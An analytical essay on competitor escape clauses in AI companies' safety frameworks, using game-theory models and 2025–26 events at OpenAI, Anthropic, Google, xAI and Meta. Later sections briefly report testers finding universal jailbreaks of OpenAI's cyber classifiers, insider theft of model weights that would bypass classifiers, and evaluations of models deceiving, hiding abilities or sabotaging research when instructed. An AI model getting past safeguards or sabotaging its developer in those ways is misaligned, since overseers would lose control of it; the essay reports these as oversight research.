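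The middle range supports the defenders of conditional promises. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In one example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its determined rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race once the other does. A firm that promised to pace no matter what would give up that threat.

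Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. In a version of the model where firms see each other's progress only when a product comes out, a firm can race in private and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At some intermediate levels of risk, pacing then continues only if the delay before a rival sees a firm's progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators within companies to shorten it.

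In an older model, knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If each of two teams considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster, and skill matters about as much as cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's skill. It rises to 67% when everyone knows everyone's skill, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks.

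Information about rivals has different effects in the two papers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams make one choice and can't respond to each other afterward, so knowing more about a rival can reveal a close race but can't deter anybody. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to retaliate, which makes deterrence possible. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with weaker incentives to cooperate.

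### How the clause can fail

In the two-firm example, A knows what B did and can't lie about it. Suppose instead that A can falsely claim that B dropped its safeguards, and has a 50% chance of being believed. This cuts A's expected penalty for breaking its word from 3 to 1.5. If B keeps its safeguards, A expects 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 from breaking its word and 6 from keeping it, so A breaks it. B expects this and drops its safeguards too, and both end up with 3.

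The conditional promise would work again only if the penalty were more than 4 or the chance of getting away with the lie were below one third. An outside body that could inspect both firms might lower the chance that far.

Schelling expected people to look for such excuses. He wrote that a negotiator who wants to back down needs a "rationalized reinterpretation" of the earlier commitment, so that people will still believe the next one. A competitor clause supplies that excuse in advance. But A could also reinterpret an unconditional promise by weakening its filter and claiming that what remains still satisfies the promise. If that claim also had a 50% chance of being believed, the unconditional promise would fail for the same reason. The critics' point therefore depends on whether it is easier to mislead people about a rival's safeguards or about one's own. Outsiders usually have poor information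 about both, although B can at least contradict a false claim about its own safeguards.

### A rival that drops regardless

A conditional promise also works only if B cares what A will do. B might think the danger is imaginary, or a government might be urging it to go ahead. If B is going to drop its safeguards whatever A does, an unconditional promise with a penalty of 3 keeps A's safeguards in place, while a conditional promise lets A remove them. A then gets 3 instead of 1, and the public is left with two unprotected models instead of one.

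Suppose B responds to the condition by keeping its safeguards with probability p, and otherwise drops them whatever A does. Under the unconditional promise, A keeps its safeguards and B drops its own, so one firm has safeguards. Under the conditional promise, both firms have safeguards with probability p and neither does otherwise, for an average of 2p firms. By this count, the conditional promise is better if p is above 50%.

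But one firm's safeguards may be worth more or less than half as much as both firms' together. If an attacker needs only one unprotected model, A's safeguards protect nobody while B has none. The condition is then better even if B is unlikely to respond, because little is lost if it doesn't. If each model is dangerous on its own, for example because it could escape its developer's control, A's safeguards are valuable whatever B does. The condition may then risk more than it is likely to gain. Much of the disagreement about escape clauses is about which of these risks matters more.

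*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, offers some evidence about p. People based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, as defenders would hope, but participants who were behind were also more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that a conditional promise may work worst on the rival that is furthest behind. People in a stylized race aren't company boards, so the result is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

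### Twelve firms

The more firms that can trigger a clause, the more likely it is that one will. Suppose a clause is triggered if any of 12 firms, the number that had published frameworks by December 2025, drops its safeguards, and each firm independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all 12 keep their safeguards is 0.9^12, or 28%, so the chance that the clause is triggered is 72%. If the company making the promise is one of the 12, it has only 11 rivals, and the chance falls to 69%.

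A matching pledge that applies only when *all* competitors are careful has the opposite problem. With 12 competitors, it would take effect only 28% of the time.

If each of the twelve firms has a 10% chance of deciding on its own to drop its safeguards, an average of 1.2 firms would drop them without escape clauses. If all twelve have the clause and use it, one firm's decision releases the other eleven, and the average rises to 8.6. Defenders could reply that firms would be more careful if they knew that dropping their safeguards would release everyone else. That is possible, but the clauses would lower the average only if they cut each firm's own chance of dropping its safeguards from 10% to below 0.9%.

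These figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. Companies respond to many of the same pressures, so their decisions aren't independent. If all twelve always acted alike, the chance of a trigger would fall to 10%. A clause might also count only rivals with comparably dangerous models, and with three such rivals the chance would be 27%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actual clauses were also narrower than the one in this example. Anthropic's 2024 footnote applied only if there was a serious risk to the world, and OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. A firm following a rule like OpenAI's would lower its safeguards only partway, though it might lower them again after the next careless release.

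Armstrong and colleagues found that the number of teams has a similar effect in a model without escape clauses. Teams in the model lower their safety little by little in response to each other until none gains by going further. With the settings described earlier and no information about anyone's skill, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. But if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters enough, additional teams make the race safer, because only weak teams then reduce safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. In most cases, though, Armstrong and colleagues recommend fewer teams and less hostility between them. They also raise the possibility of agreements that would stop teams from continuing to lower their safety.

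### Five small steps

A marginal-risk clause can fail even if every company measures accurately and tells the truth. Suppose five releases in a row each raise the total risk by 10%. If the total starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161. That is a 61% increase, but each developer could truthfully report that its release added only 10%.

A rule that capped total risk at 25% above its starting level would block the third release. The same 25% limit never blocks a release if each developer compares its model with its rivals' latest models, because each step is only 10%.

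*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk. The warning is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can't effectively recall one that people have already downloaded, so a bad comparison can do permanent harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing. It also found that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and their competitors' models, so two companies could report the same marginal risk but be measuring it against different things.

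*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies this criticism to Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses, which it says anchor standards to "industry practice rather than absolute risk levels." To address this, a developer that uses a marginal-risk clause should also report the total risk against a fixed starting point, but nobody has a good way to measure that total. The 10% steps in this calculation are far more precise than anything a developer could report.

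### What the numbers leave out

The two-firm scores leave out the public. Both firms prefer 6 to 3, but an accident could do far more harm to other people than to either company, so an outcome that suits the firms might be unacceptable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they took some of the wider losses into account.

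Treating a commitment as either kept or dropped is also too simple. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that others may be unable to tell whether it is keeping to an agreement. These ambiguities matter more when a commitment is conditional, because someone has to decide whether a rival's partial or accidental failure triggers the escape clause. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness can be useful in repeated games, so that a misunderstanding doesn't end cooperation permanently. An escape clause could allow for forgiveness by requiring a developer to wait before lowering a safeguard, or by specifying when the safeguard must be restored.

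The scores may not form a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is dangerous enough, a firm that drops its safeguards alone might get 5 instead of 8. Each firm would then keep its safeguards whenever the other did, because 6 beats 5, and neither would need a promise or penalty. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, makes a similar argument that, under certain conditions, a country's self-interest favors a moratorium over racing to superintelligence. If that is true of companies as well, changing what they believe about the danger might do more than changing the wording of their frameworks.

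The example also leaves out antitrust law. A and B might agree that both will keep their safeguards, but an article in Lawfare warns that a pause could violate US antitrust law if it works like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to release products. The same article quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The example settles all three by assuming that A sees B's choice perfectly, the game ends before anyone has to restore a safeguard, and the penalty applies automatically.

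Finally, A can't change its promise in the example, but a real developer can withdraw one before having to keep it. The reaction to a withdrawal gives a rough idea of the size of F. If customers, employees and regulators hardly react when a company drops an important promise, the penalty for breaking it was probably small too. In that case, neither an unconditional nor a conditional version would have restrained the company much.

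### What each side should expect

If defenders of escape clauses are right, a company will use its clause openly and only when the condition is met, and burdensome unconditional promises won't last. If critics are right, companies will prefer quieter ways to lower their standards, and careless firms will lead others to lower theirs. Critics disagree among themselves on the table's last two questions. Some think a company would honor an unconditional promise, while others doubt that any voluntary promise would hold without a law behind it. The table uses the first view because only that view favors unconditional promises over conditional ones. Its entries are inferences from the arguments, not forecasts that either side has published.

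| Question | Defenders should expect | Critics should expect | Evidence against defenders | Evidence against critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers invoke the clauses openly? | Yes, when a rival meets the condition, with reasons and evidence | Rarely; they will change thresholds, tests or definitions instead | A developer weakens a safeguard because of a rival but never invokes its clause | A developer invokes its clause publicly, with evidence that outsiders can check |
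| Will standards sink to the weakest firm's? | No; firms will stay above careless rivals and sometimes match careful ones | Yes, perhaps in small steps | Several firms with clauses cut safeguards after one careless release | Firms with clauses keep or strengthen safeguards despite a careless rival |
| What will happen to unconditional promises? | Developers will reinterpret or drop them once they become costly | Developers will mostly keep them, because breaking them is visible and damaging | A developer keeps one at serious cost while its rivals do less | Developers break or drop them and suffer little for it |
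| Will any developer slow down alone? | Seldom, unless it has a clear lead or the delay is short | Yes, if it has made a firm promise and the danger is clear | A developer without a clear lead stops for a long time and remains influential | A developer reaches the point at which it promised to stop, and carries on |

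## April 2025: OpenAI's clause and the reaction to it

OpenAI gave its competitor clause a prominent place. On April 15, 2025, it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which put the clause in a new section titled "Marginal risk." OpenAI noted the addition in the change log and summarized it in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic had put its own exception in a footnote six months earlier.

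The clause applies if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. Such a model could raise the existing risk of severe harm and, OpenAI wrote, "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards." Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI could then change the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area of capability, so a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not let OpenAI relax its protections against cyberattacks.

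OpenAI justified the clause only by marginal risk. It did not claim a right to lower safeguards because a rival was ahead or taking its customers, and a rival that overtook OpenAI with good safeguards would not trigger the clause.

### The four conditions

OpenAI set no special procedure for deciding whether the conditions hold, so its usual one presumably applies. Under that procedure, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, though the board can reverse the decision.

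OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done what the clause describes. OpenAI does not define rigor, and the evidence would often be hard to get. It tests versions of its own models that hardly ever refuse dangerous requests, but it can't get such a version of a rival's model unless the rival lets people download the model. If a rival's model won't answer a question about weapons, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has a good filter. If the model answers freely, both the ability and the missing filter are obvious, so the most blatant cases are the easiest to confirm. It is much harder to judge from outside how a rival monitors users and secures its model's files, and a model that a rival has built but not released may be impossible to test. The framework covers those unreleased models, while the announcement mentions only releases. Outsiders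 could repeat OpenAI's tests on a released model, but OpenAI did not promise to publish its evidence or name the rival.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anyone can check whether a company has made a statement, but people would notice a missing one only if they learned of the weaker safeguard some other way. The statement could be very short, since OpenAI only has to acknowledge the adjustment, whereas METR's 2023 proposal would have required a developer to declare that its own scaling was no longer safe. In the announcement, OpenAI listed the acknowledgment among the things it "would first" do, which suggests that the acknowledgment would come before the change, but the framework doesn't specify an order.

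OpenAI must also assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm." It has not put a number on "meaningfully," chosen a method or promised to publish the result, so an outsider could check very little. The condition should still rule out some uses of the clause. For example, if a rival has built a dangerous model that nobody outside the rival company can use, a weaker filter on OpenAI's model would give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

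Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer." The other developer is the careless rival that triggered the clause, so OpenAI doesn't have to match its own previous safeguards, the industry average or any fixed standard. In the announcement, OpenAI promises only "a level more protective," without the comparison, so people who read nothing else might have expected a higher minimum.

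That minimum could be low. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that OpenAI requires a filter that stops 95% of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model with a filter that stops 20%. OpenAI could switch to a filter that stops 25% and still be more protective than the rival.

The effect on overall risk depends on how similar the two filters' weaknesses are. With only the rival's model available, 80% of attackers succeed. If the same tricks work on both models, anyone who fails against the rival's filter also fails against OpenAI's, and the figure stays at 80%. But if success on the two models is independent, 95% of attackers who try both will succeed, compared with 81% under OpenAI's original filter. So a safeguard can be better than the rival's and still add a lot of risk. In that case, only OpenAI's private assessment of overall risk would prevent the change.

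"More protective" is also ambiguous when companies use several safeguards. A rival might have a poor filter but excellent security, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would weigh the two. Two companies with the same clause could each conclude that the other was less careful and cut their own safeguards. OpenAI promises to "share information to validate this claim," but doesn't say with whom. Independent testers could try the same attacks on both companies' filters, but they would need inside information to compare their other safeguards.

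OpenAI's employees are somewhat better able to check all this. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information, and they may report suspected violations.

### Weaker safeguards without the clause

OpenAI can take rivals' weak safeguards into account without using the clause. Before OpenAI releases any model with High capability, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, including "any public evidence" of their safeguards. If a rival releases a badly protected model, the group could decide that a weaker filter on OpenAI's next model is sufficient. The group would only need to review public evidence, and the clause's duties to acknowledge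 the change and stay more protective than the rival would not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the comparison, but it may redact or summarize what it publishes.

"Sufficiently minimize" is vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. The framework lists filters, monitoring and access limits only as examples. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had weakened a safeguard because it never specified how good the safeguard had to be.

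These routes weaken the defenders' case more than anything in the clause does, because a company has little reason to make an embarrassing announcement if it can reach the same result through an ordinary release decision.

### Would OpenAI release a "critical risk" model?

The next day, Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. They were right that the clause extends to the most dangerous models, since it covers rivals' systems at both the High and Critical levels and none of OpenAI's own requirements are exempt from it. OpenAI's safeguard guidelines include the required halt in development for a Critical model, so OpenAI could argue that the clause allows it to lift the halt too.

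But Goldman and Kahn's summary leaves out most of the conditions. The clause applies only if the rival with a similar model also lacks comparable safeguards and OpenAI meets the other requirements. The phrase "critical risk" is also misleading. The old framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated above medium. In the new one, High and Critical describe what a model can do before any safeguards. OpenAI could therefore release a model with Critical capability under its ordinary rules, even if no rival had released a similar one, if it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

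In April 2025 the question was still hypothetical. OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not yet written the safeguard standard for Critical models, so the only requirement it could have relaxed for them was the halt.

The conditions should also be hardest to meet at the Critical level. A Critical biological model might help an expert create a new disease that could kill millions. If a rival were already selling such a model to the public, OpenAI might plausibly argue that its own better-protected version added little risk. If the rival had built one but not released it, OpenAI's release would create the public danger. OpenAI might still cite the rival as a reason to resume development, but it would have to show that a second company working on such a model without adequate safeguards did not meaningfully raise the chance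 of a disaster.

### What the critics objected to

Much of the early criticism was about other changes to OpenAI's framework, not the competitor clause. Several experts quoted in Fortune objected that OpenAI had stopped covering the risk that its models could manipulate people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," although he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

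In response to the new policy, Max Tegmark told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and that companies were openly racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the danger. Gary Marcus thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and took it as a signal that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone."

Neither critic discussed the conditions in those short comments, but their argument doesn't depend on how the conditions are worded. OpenAI justified the clause on the grounds of marginal risk, while the critics expected the company to act under racing pressure. Both could be true, since a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to find that the added risk is low.

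Other events that month made this worry more plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance." OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That reason did not depend on any competitor's behavior. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations.

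Coggins and colleagues published a more systematic analysis in September 2025. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible and for whom, to examine the powers of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. On their scale, a policy *demands* an action if nobody can get around it, *requests* it if somebody can, and *allows* it if the policy is neutral. They found that OpenAI's framework requests some tests and safeguards but demands none. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or bypass the group, and Coggins and colleagues also classify the board's power to overrule him as a request. They conclude that he may deploy highly dangerous models, "especially if other developers do so."

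If they are right, the clause adds little to what the chief executive could do already. But their standard is very strict. They argue in part that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file," which is true of every voluntary policy. An unconditional promise would fail the same test, so their result can't show that the competitor clause weakened OpenAI's commitments. Their finding about who decides is more useful, because it means all four conditions depend largely on one person's judgment. They also say the clause encourages OpenAI to tolerate more danger, which seems too strong for a conditional permission.

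Stein-Perlman took a different view and called the marginal-risk section good. He particularly liked the promise to stay more protective than the rival, though he didn't trust OpenAI to keep it. He was harsher about the company than most of the critics, calling it "very untrustworthy on AI safety," and he expected its leaders to do what they wanted whatever the advisory group or the board thought. But he still preferred a company that had promised to announce its adjustment and share evidence over one that hadn't.

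### Does public acknowledgment make the clause costly?

OpenAI had already answered the charge of a race to the bottom in the clause itself, saying it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid one. That would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards most of the way to that company's level.

In the change log, OpenAI presented the clause as a way of "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry." It didn't explain how the clause would do this, but it would probably be through public acknowledgment. If OpenAI announced that it was lowering a safeguard because of a careless rival, the announcement would draw attention to both companies. OpenAI would find it hard to prove publicly that its safeguards were still better than the rival's without revealing which rival it meant, and the rival would then have good reason to dispute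 the claim. A company might keep an expensive safeguard to avoid the attention and the dispute.

Stein-Perlman's defense of the clause partly contradicts the preceding argument, which relies on it being difficult for OpenAI to admit to inadequate safeguards. He suggested that the clause could make it "cheaper for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate." With the clause, OpenAI could announce an adjustment that its policy allows instead of having to confess to breaking the policy.

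Suppose secretly weakening a safeguard would do OpenAI 10 units of harm if people found out, and there is a 30% chance they would. The expected harm is 3 units. If openly admitting the change would do 5 units of harm because it means admitting to a broken promise, the company will prefer secrecy. If the clause reduces the harm from an admission to 2 units, the company will prefer to be open.

But the clause has also lowered the penalty for weakening the safeguard from 3 to 2. If the burden of keeping the safeguard is 2.5, OpenAI would keep it without the clause and weaken it with the clause. The public would get more honesty but less protection. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of these cuts would have happened in secret anyway. Someone with Stein-Perlman's low opinion of OpenAI has more reason to accept it than someone who thinks the company would have kept an unconditional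 promise.

Two months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, offered another defense in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It compared fixed baselines with marginal-risk assessments and acknowledged that fixed baselines are clearer and more consistent, but warned that they "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards." This argument rests on racing pressure, which OpenAI had kept out of its clause. It gives some support to Tegmark and Marcus, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had the same motive.

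### How other developers treat their rivals

Google instead considers other developers' models as part of its ordinary risk assessment. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the rules for its most advanced models, allows Google to go ahead with a model that reaches a dangerous capability level if the remaining risk is acceptable. When assessing misuse, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, Google says, the marginal risk of releasing its own "is likely low."

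xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has no competitor clause. The company promises to proceed only if it finds the risks from its own model acceptable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement of its latest framework, doesn't mention competitors' safeguards either. The table compares these three companies with OpenAI. METR's count of twelve developers with published frameworks also includes Microsoft and Amazon, which the table leaves out.

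| Developer and date | Competitor clause | Trigger | Disclosure duty | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, in a separate section | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the adjustment publicly and share evidence that its own safeguards are better | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
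| Google, April 2026 | Yes, as a factor in ordinary risk assessments | Similar public models have weaker safeguards or security | None for using the comparison | Risk that Google judges acceptable; its security may simply match that of similar models |
| xAI, June 2026 | No | None | None tied to competitors | Risk that xAI judges acceptable |
| Meta, April 2026 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | Reports with test results and reasons for release, not tied to competitors | The standards in Meta's own framework |

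Google's version is easier to use than OpenAI's clause because Google doesn't have to rigorously confirm that a rival has been careless, announce that it has relied on the comparison, or do better than the rival. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety," but a model that passes the assessment because a rival's model is equally dangerous might not meet that description. In practice, Google's rule resembles OpenAI's less visible option of counting rivals' models as baseline risk.

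Google is more careful when it assesses the danger that a model could escape human control or greatly speed up AI research, because it doesn't list competitors' weak safeguards among the reasons to accept the risk of a release. This makes sense because a model that escapes control is a new danger whatever rivals have released. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its capability areas, including self-improvement, so only the general condition on overall risk would require OpenAI to draw the same distinction. For security against theft, Google does allow comparisons with competitors in both cases.

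Google makes a different argument, about collective action. It recommends strong security for models that could fully automate its AI research, but says this security "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." Elsewhere it argues that certain protections would work for society only if all the relevant companies adopted similar ones. That may well be true of security, since thieves can choose the easiest target. But a company that believes its own protections do little good alone can easily justify delaying them.

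The lack of a clause at xAI doesn't show that xAI is stricter, because it could take rivals into account without one. It decides for itself what counts as acceptable, and its risk assessments may draw on market analysis and forecasts of general trends. Meta's announcement is weak evidence that it has no such clause, because a company can leave an exception out of its summary, as Anthropic did in 2024. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the company promises to deploy only models that meet its standards. It also promises reports on its most capable models, which would give outsiders a chance to see whether a competitor's release had influenced a decision.

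## May 2025 to early 2026: what developers did while the clauses stood

Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's marginal-risk section were both in force from May 2025 until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. None of the company documents, news reports and studies that follow mentions a developer invoking either clause. Open use should have left a public record, because OpenAI had promised to announce any adjustment and Anthropic would have had to publish its changed policy. But a company might still have quietly weakened a safeguard because of a rival without leaving any record.

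It is also unclear whether anyone had grounds to use a clause. xAI is one candidate for the careless rival. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack skills in a draft of that framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version that August. But OpenAI had no cyber safeguards of its own to relax in response, because it had not yet rated any of its models High in cybersecurity.

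### Safeguards before proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 protections. A model requires these protections if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections while it kept testing, and reserved the right to remove them.

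The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It wanted them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses, rather than withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data slow the copying of these large files.

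Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" and warned that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, so it had to vet organizations that wanted exemptions. It also had to pay outsiders who found jailbreaks. It didn't say how much any of this cost. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the model may not have needed the protection.

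OpenAI first released a system under its own safeguards for High biological capability in July 2025, also as a precaution. The system was ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic had therefore acted about two months before OpenAI, although OpenAI's models may not have been as dangerous when Anthropic acted. Because at least one rival had comparable protections by July, the biology rating was a weaker test of whether OpenAI would accept a burden alone.

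OpenAI's next precautionary rating was in cybersecurity. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, and treated the model as High because the company could not rule out that it had reached that threshold. A model is High in this area if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. It succeeded in 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

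OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. It considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, separately tested it on multi-stage attacks.

The rating led to safeguards that inconvenienced customers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges how dangerous they are, the same arrangement OpenAI had used for biology. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the reasoning model. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 24% of the answers it flagged belonged to the high-risk categories. OpenAI sends some suspicious requests to a less capable model and asks people who often use advanced security functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access through its programming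 interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. This was a commercial sacrifice, because OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in AI coding.

In the system card, OpenAI didn't compare these safeguards with its rivals', so it isn't clear whether any competitor had done the same. It did predict that powerful cyber capabilities would spread rapidly across the industry, and it used that prediction to justify giving more help to people who defend computer systems. A company looking for a marginal-risk argument could have used the same prediction to justify weaker safeguards.

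This is evidence against the critics' most pessimistic expectations. Both companies accepted safeguards they might have avoided by insisting on proof of danger, even while competing hard with each other. But neither had to accept a months-long halt in development. Their safeguards also allowed compromise. OpenAI's testers found six complete universal jailbreaks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it would fix the weaknesses and that its monitoring could catch users who got past the safeguards.

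### Models without safety reports

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and safety. But in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time, weeks before it published a safety report, and the first version of the report had few details. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

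The White House promise of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company could therefore release a capable model that fell short of the frontier without breaking the literal promise. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was such a model. Miranda Bogen concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far," telling Goldman and Kahn that developers were launching models well before the documents they had promised, or entirely without them.

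Missing reports leave even less evidence about a rival's safeguards, which makes the competitor clauses harder to apply honestly. A developer may have tested and protected a model without telling anyone, so a missing report doesn't mean that the model lacks safeguards. The clauses would not have excused a missing report, because they cover safeguards, not reporting.

### Anthropic's security standard

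On May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. Until then, the only attackers the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning people inside the company who work for a government. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee who decided to steal the model for money.

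Anthropic called this a minor revision and listed it in its public version history. The change was more important than that suggests, because someone with authorized access doesn't have to break in, and could steal the weights and run the model without any of the new classifiers. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it still planned to improve protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky later wrote that defending against technically skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time the company had.

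If he is right, Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4, released it in breach of its standard, or changed the standard. Karnofsky describes confusion inside the company about what the standard meant, so Anthropic may also have thought that the old wording never required so much. In either case, an ordinary amendment was enough, and the competitor footnote played no visible part.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the main promise, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4, including tests to warn that a model was nearing that level, before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that requirement when it reorganized its safety levels in October 2024. By May 2025 its policy had broad capability thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests.

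### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of violating its own framework, which California law now requires it to follow. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. Misalignment here means the risk that a model will work against its developer by deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

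OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in this model. In the system card, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

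The answer depends on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admits it can't measure well. It had no robust test and relied on substitutes, such as a general test of how well models work in a computer terminal. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." US government testers also saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. These observations make OpenAI's confidence harder to justify, though they don't prove that the model crossed whatever line the company had in mind.

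OpenAI had some evidence that the model was unlikely to act against the company. Its monitoring of employees' use suggested a low tendency toward misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found low rates of covert deception. Apollo also found the model very good at sabotage when instructed to attempt it. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring took place after the fact and would not be enough to formally demonstrate that its safeguards controlled the risks of internal use.

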